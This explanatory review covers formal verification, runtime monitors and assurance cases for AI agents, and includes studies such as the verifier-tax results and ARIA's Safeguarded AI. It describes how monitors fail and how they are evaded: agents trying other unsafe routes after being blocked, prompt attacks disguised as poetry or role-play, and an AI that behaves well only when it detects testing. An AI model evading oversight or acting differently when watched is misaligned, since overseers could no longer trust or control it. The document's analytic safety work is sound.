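Monitors that depend on classifiers need to allow for the classifiers' mistakes. Suppose a private address leaks only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 1% of addresses. Then 0.01% of addresses leak if the detectors' mistakes are independent, but 1% leak if both miss the same unusual addresses. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes upper bounds on the probability of such failures that hold however the mistakes are correlated. For these two detectors,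 such a bound can't be lower than 1%.

### The verifier tax

Blocking bad actions doesn't necessarily produce good results. The safe success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking the specification. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate on τ-bench over 2,970 runs with two small open-weight models. In the version with a full safety check, the same language model made a plan, proposed an action, and then checked the action against the shop's or airline's policy.

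| Language model and tasks | Success without verifier | Safe success without verifier | Success with policy verifier | Safe success with policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In the study's best-known result, the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. Blocked agents often failed to find a permitted way to finish, or tried another unsafe route.

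The safe success rate was no lower with the verifier than without it, and it was higher for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, so the results do not show that blocking lowered it. The "tax" in the title is the extra computation, since the agents with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the basic agent. Checking accounts for only part of that increase, because those agents also had a planning step that the basic agent lacked.

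The verifier was also instructed to approve one whole class of calls, but the later audit counted some of those calls as violations. In the retail tasks, the audit found a violation in nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's runs. The 94% therefore can't refer to everything the audit counted. Sah and colleagues propose replacing this part of the verifier with ordinary software that checks where the data in each call came from.

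After three rejections in a row, the agent's last proposal ran anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, and counting them as failures hardly changes the results.

Dantas and colleagues, whose searches ran until the end of August 2026, report no independent replication. But Agent-C's tests used the same benchmark, and what Kamath and colleagues call "utility" is the safe success rate. Their results on the ordinary retail tasks look very different:

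| Language model | Checker | Safe success without checker | Safe success with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call | 25.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 25.5% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 71.0% | 73.6% |

The two studies' figures can't be compared directly because they used different agents, simulated customers and definitions of a violation. Within Agent-C's tests, however, explicit rules gave a higher safe success rate than the language-model judge for all three Qwen models, on both retail and airline tasks. This suggests that the verifier-tax study's result was disappointing largely because it used a small language model as the verifier. Agent-C's search for a permitted call probably helps too, though Agent-C did slightly worse than AgentSpec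 with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks.

Safe success counts only tasks completed without breaking a rule, so a checker can raise it by blocking a violation if the agent then completes the task within the rules. With GPT-5 on the retail tasks, Agent-C eliminated violations in 8.1% of runs, but safe success rose by only 2.6 percentage points. Most of those runs apparently still failed, though without breaking a rule.

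GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025. A monitor helps less on ordinary tasks when the model already breaks fewer rules, but it would still be worthwhile against customers who try to manipulate the agent.

### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of safeguards is robust against every adaptive prompt attack. The proof is in Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and Vassilev's article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. The proof falls well short of showing that the conclusion holds for all monitors, which would weaken the case for the methods described above.

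It assumes that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, which is reasonable because an attacker can always add harmless text to a forbidden one. It also assumes a checker that accepts only valid proofs of true statements. These statements have the form "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so for any n the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

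A program could go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x, and then output x. Suppose the fixed part of the program takes 10,000 bits and n is a million. Writing down n takes 20 bits, so the whole program is 10,020 bits long. If it found such a proof, it would output x despite being far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the proven statement. So for large n, the checker can never accept a proof of any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

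Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem, because the unprovable statements concern the length of programs, not whether a prompt is forbidden. The search program even has to be able to list the forbidden prompts. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because the theorem applies to it but no attack gets past it. A second theorem, which covers prompts of limited length, uses the same kind of statement and has the same gap.

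The attacks described in the article are a better reason than the theorem to doubt fixed filters for free text. Attackers hide a request in poetry or role-play, or build up to it over many messages. The article recommends continuing to search for new attacks and update the safeguards, which makes sense with or without the theorem. The proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a prompt that works.

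The refund monitor checks a short list of tool calls and doesn't need to understand prompts, so it blocks a refund to an unverified customer however the request is worded. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes a more relevant limit. If an agent may write and run arbitrary programs, a checker that never approves an unsafe program must also reject some safe ones.

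## Combining proofs, simulations and monitors into one safety argument

The refund monitor blocks payments to unverified customers but can't detect mistakes in the identity check, and tests of the identity check don't cover what the payment software does with the result. An assurance case combines such evidence into one argument that a system is acceptable for its intended use. It starts with a claim, divides it into sub-claims that would together establish it, gives evidence for each, and lists the assumptions that remain. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher et al., 2020) cites a review of 82 publications that found assurance cases mostly in transport, energy, medicine and the military.

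For the refund agent, the claim could be "at most one chat in 5,000 ends with a payment to an impostor":

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption left over |
|---|---|---|
| The software pays only customers who passed the identity check | Proof | Nothing bypasses the verified software |
| At most 1% of impostors pass the check | 299 staged attempts, none successful (95% confidence) | Real impostors are no better than the testers |
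| At most 2% of chats come from impostors | Last year's logs | The logs count all impostors, and their share doesn't rise |

Multiplying 2% by 1% gives 0.02%, or one chat in 5,000. The last assumption looks weakest, because the logs contain only the impostors who were caught. If two out of three impostors went unnoticed, the true share is 6% and the limit rises to about one chat in 1,700.

### Proofs that rely on each other

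In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part of a system has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. A proof for each part shows that its guarantee holds whenever its assumption does. Another proof shows that the contracts together imply the requirement for the whole system.

Dennis describes a search-and-rescue rover that has to recharge when its battery runs low. The argument has four steps:

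1. If the battery is low and the rover isn't already heading for the charger, the agent that carries out plans asks the agent that sets goals for a recharge.
2. If the rover needs a recharge, the goal-setting agent makes the charger the target.
3. Every route from the route planner includes the current target.
4. Given a route to the charger, the first agent tells the controls to follow it.

AJPF, the checker for BDI programs, checked the two agents, and a different tool checked the route planner. The combined result is that if every proposed route is too long for the battery, the rover eventually has a plan to reach the charger, unless no route exists. This doesn't guarantee that the rover gets there, since it may already be too far away.

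The argument also has a gap, because AJPF checked the goal-setting agent only for particular positions, while its contract covers all positions. The printed formula also makes an exception when some route exists, rather than when none does, so almost any situation would satisfy it. This is probably a misprint, but a reviewer of an assurance case should look for such errors.

Contracts can also be circular. Suppose cart A's contract guarantees that A eventually finishes if B does, and B's contract guarantees that B eventually finishes if A does. If both wait forever, both contracts hold, though neither cart finishes. Circular contracts can work for safety properties if each contract guarantees that its part behaves correctly at the next step, provided that the others have done so up to now. If all parts start safely, none can be the first to violate its contract.

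Some assumptions concern the outside world, so nothing guarantees that they hold. Dennis's cruise control, for example, relied on assumptions about the driver. The researchers used one formal description to generate both the environment for the proof and the monitor for the motorway simulation, so the monitor checked the same assumptions that the proof used.

### When two safeguards fail together

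Suppose a team has proved that a delivery robot's decision program avoids every obstacle that the perception system reports correctly. Perception fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters with an obstacle. A separate monitor can stop the robot, but it misses 10% of hazards. The robot hits something only if both fail in the same encounter.

If the two errors are independent, this happens in 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of encounters, or 1 in 10,000. Without that assumption, the bound stays at 1 in 1,000. In a million encounters, perception fails 1,000 times and the monitor misses 100,000 hazards, so the monitor's misses could include all 1,000 perception failures.

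Fog could cause much of this overlap. If half of perception's failures happen in fog, where the monitor misses 90% of hazards, and the monitor misses 10% in the other half, it misses 50% of hazards when perception has failed. The robot then hits something in 1 of 2,000 encounters. If fog is rare, the monitor's miss rate across all encounters will still be close to 10%.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) also requires failures to be independent before their rates are multiplied. Its examples include different sensors on a car and several AI models that look for malicious inputs. Independence seems harder to justify for the AI models, which may miss the same inputs because they were trained on similar data.

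Running the monitor on encounters in which perception failed would settle the question. If it missed 30 hazards out of 300, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate in such encounters would be about 7–14%. If perception fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 encounters, the robot would then hit something once every 7,000 to 14,000 encounters. Recording 300 natural failures takes about 300,000 encounters. A simulator can produce failures faster, but the results apply to the real robot only if the simulated failures have the same causes as real ones.

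The proof and the tests must also use the same definition of "correctly". If the proof assumes that each reported position is within 10 cm, but the testers counted only obstacles that perception missed entirely, a half-metre error would break the proof's assumption without being counted in the tests.

### Three methods that correct each other

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, used a formal model, a simulator and a real robot to study the same task. The robot holds out an object and lets go once its sensors indicate that the person is looking at it, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. They estimated how often the handover succeeds:

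| Method | First result | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | 100.0% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% of 100 runs | 87.8% of 500 runs |
| Real robot with ten volunteers | 88% of 100 trials | – |

The first disagreement arose because the formal model left out the possibility that the robot drops the object. The simulator was wrong too, since the simulated robot dropped it in about 20% of runs, while the real robot dropped it in only 3 of 100 hardware tests.

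The formal model had a second error. It let the robot keep reading its sensors until all of them gave the right answer, even though the measured error rates were for whole handovers, not single readings. As a result, the model still predicted almost 100% success with those rates. The prediction fell to 90.0% when the model allowed only one reading per handover, to 88.2% when it also included dropped objects, and to 88.0% when it also included a software crash.

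Only the simulator revealed the crash, which happened in one of 500 runs when the motion-planning software didn't respond in time and the control program had no code to deal with this. A fault that occurs in 0.2% of runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 trials. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the crash may never occur on the real robot.

The final agreement is weak evidence that the corrected versions are right. The formal model now effectively multiplies four success rates (0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880), and the first three come from the same trials whose result the model matches. The researchers had also tuned the simulator to those trials. A new set of trials would test the corrected versions better.

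The simulation and the physical trials also gave different results for the requirement that the robot hand over the object if the person is ready. The simulated robot did so in all 446 runs, while the real one failed in 10 of 98 trials. The simulator's checker treated a person as ready only if the sensors registered them as ready, so a sensor error could never count as a failure.

### What regulators would have to specify

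For aircraft and medical devices, a regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough. Fisher and colleagues point out that current certification often assumes engineers can identify a fixed list of hazards in advance. A household robot may meet hazards that nobody listed, and an agent that keeps learning may create new ones.

They propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers, so that each can have its own kind of evidence:

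- The reactions layer handles low-level control, like an autopilot.
- The rules layer follows explicit rules in normal situations, like the rules of the air.
- The principles layer handles situations that the rules don't cover, or in which it may be right to break them.

A drone that is about to crash should enter forbidden airspace over empty land if the alternative is to crash in a town. An agent's switch between rules and principles in exceptional situations also needs checking. An agent that is too quick to judge its situation exceptional can act in ways that no proof about its rules covers. Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it decided on poor evidence that a real developer was simulated.

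Regulators would also have to write down things they take for granted in people, such as a pilot's wish to survive, which a pilot's licence doesn't test. Software may pass a written exam by memorising the answers, so it needs tests in which it has to apply the knowledge. Fisher and colleagues also want regulators to state how much work the system must handle, because an automated air traffic controller could avoid causing collisions by grounding every plane.

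The rules layer could use checks like those in *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026). The paper builds a checker from small functions, each of which outputs the type that the next one needs. The pipeline always terminates. It checks a given finite trace against rules such as "this condition triggers that action" or "these actions may not happen together". Like a monitor, it proves nothing about other traces.

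The method assumes that the rules don't conflict, but its definition of consistency compares them only in pairs. For example, three rules for the carts in WW could say that A must go, that B must go, and that they must not go together. Any two of these are compatible, so the set counts as consistent, but no step can satisfy all three. The pipeline would correctly reject every step from WW, but the designer would have to work out that the rules were at fault.

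### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. It would have three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including uncertainties that nobody can express as a probability.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
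- A verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm, which other people can audit.

The carts had the same three components, but this world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it simplifies, it should include some outcomes that can't happen rather than miss any that can.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in an AI system's safety. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system may also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They draw a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, before better theory reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

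The strongest objection is that nobody can build the world model. A comment on Nora Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that such a model could be both sound and useful. Another comment there asks how anyone would model human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. A world model in which any sentence might make any reader do anything would be cautious enough, but a verifier using it could approve only a chatbot that never says anything.

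One reply, from Martinez Suñe, is that the approach doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This corrects a common misreading but doesn't answer the objection, because a collision probability that ignores the carts' doorway is as wrong as a proof that ignores it.

A better reply is to start where good formal models exist, such as in software security. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But that success doesn't help us model a chatbot's effect on its users.

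The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and a monitor can detect when the world departs from that model. The first comment's other argument, that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, is therefore less convincing.

Developers could also train a world model on data instead of writing it by hand. But Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions don't establish safety. A world model could predict 99.9% of the carts' steps correctly and be wrong only in the doorway. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a simpler, symbolic model alongside the predictive one, so that a verifier can analyse the symbolic model and the agent can correct it during use. The paper is mostly a research agenda, though it builds on methods that measure how closely such an abstraction matches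 the original model.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a theoretical objection similar to Vassilev's, arguing that every sound verification system has limits that more computing power can't remove. Designers can still choose systems that are easy to verify.

The largest test of this idea is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

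The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled a machine-learning project because general AI models would probably soon have the necessary skills. ARIA later cancelled a planned round of funding for physical applications too. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann, the new director, writes that £18 million has moved from machine learning to verification tools. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

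The results ARIA has highlighted are preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses for AI. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. In August 2026, ARIA was still inviting proposals and expected to fund only a few. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it may yet produce a convincing demonstration. However, its change of focus leaves the objection about modelling people unanswered.

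### How strong the published evidence is

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims in their review of 38 studies. They used GRADE, a scale from medicine with four levels: high, moderate, low and very low.

| Claim | Support | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| No language-model agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | 1 study, 16 agents | Moderate |
| Over 90% of translations into LTL are well formed | At least 4 studies | Moderate |
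| Only 24.8–34.2% of translations into PDDL are correct | 1 benchmark | Very low |
| Enforcing LTL rules gives 100% compliance in closed domains | 2 studies | Very low |
| Graph checks find workflow defects in under a second | 1 study | Very low |
| A probabilistic monitor warns up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | 1 study | Very low |
| Blocking unsafe actions lowers safe success (the "verifier tax") | 1 study | Very low |
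| Self-criticism improves plans by about 20% | 1 study | Very low |
| Proofs written in Dafny succeed 86% of the time | 1 study | Very low |

"Very low" means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. The ratings are fairly generous, because GRADE starts observational studies at "low" but Dantas and colleagues started each claim at "high". They suggest that stricter readers lower every rating by one level.

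The scale suits some claims better than others. Agent-C's full compliance follows largely from its design, so repeating the benchmark would add little. The scale also doesn't penalize age separately, and the first claim is rated "moderate" even though it concerns agents from 2024.

Given the low ratings, a developer shouldn't use a failure rate from a paper in an assurance case. A rate measured on two small language models in a simulated shop is poor evidence about a different agent in a real shop.

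### What to recheck after a change

An assurance case applies to one version of a system. How much of it survives a change depends on what each piece of evidence assumed:

| What changed | What still holds | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The language model or its prompt | Proofs that allow for any output, and comparisons of permission rules | Simulated failure rates, predictions learned from old runs, and how often the agent and the monitor fail together |
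| A tool | Proofs that don't depend on that tool | The tool's permissions, the workflow paths that lead to it, and propositions based on its results |
| Another agent | Guarantees that hold whatever the others do | Equilibrium results, simulations with the old agent, and contracts that relied on it |
| The customers or surroundings | Proofs that assume nothing about them | The mix of test scenarios and the monitor's error rates |

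Dantas and colleagues describe two systems that specify concerns such as memory, tool calls and human approval separately. A team can then recheck one group of properties without redoing the others, but only if the changed part still meets its old contract. Suppose an identity service used to return "pass" or "fail", and an update adds "uncertain". If the payment software accepts everything except "fail", it will now pay customers whose identity is uncertain, although nobody changed it.

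Improving one component can invalidate old evidence about another. Suppose the delivery robot's errors were independent, so that perception failed 1,000 times in a million encounters and the monitor missed 100 (10%) of those hazards. An update then halves perception's failures but fixes only cases that the monitor was already catching. There are still 100 collisions, but the monitor now misses 20% of the hazards that perception gets wrong. A team that reuses the old 10% will report a collision rate of 1 in 20,000 encounters, when it is still 1 in 10,000.
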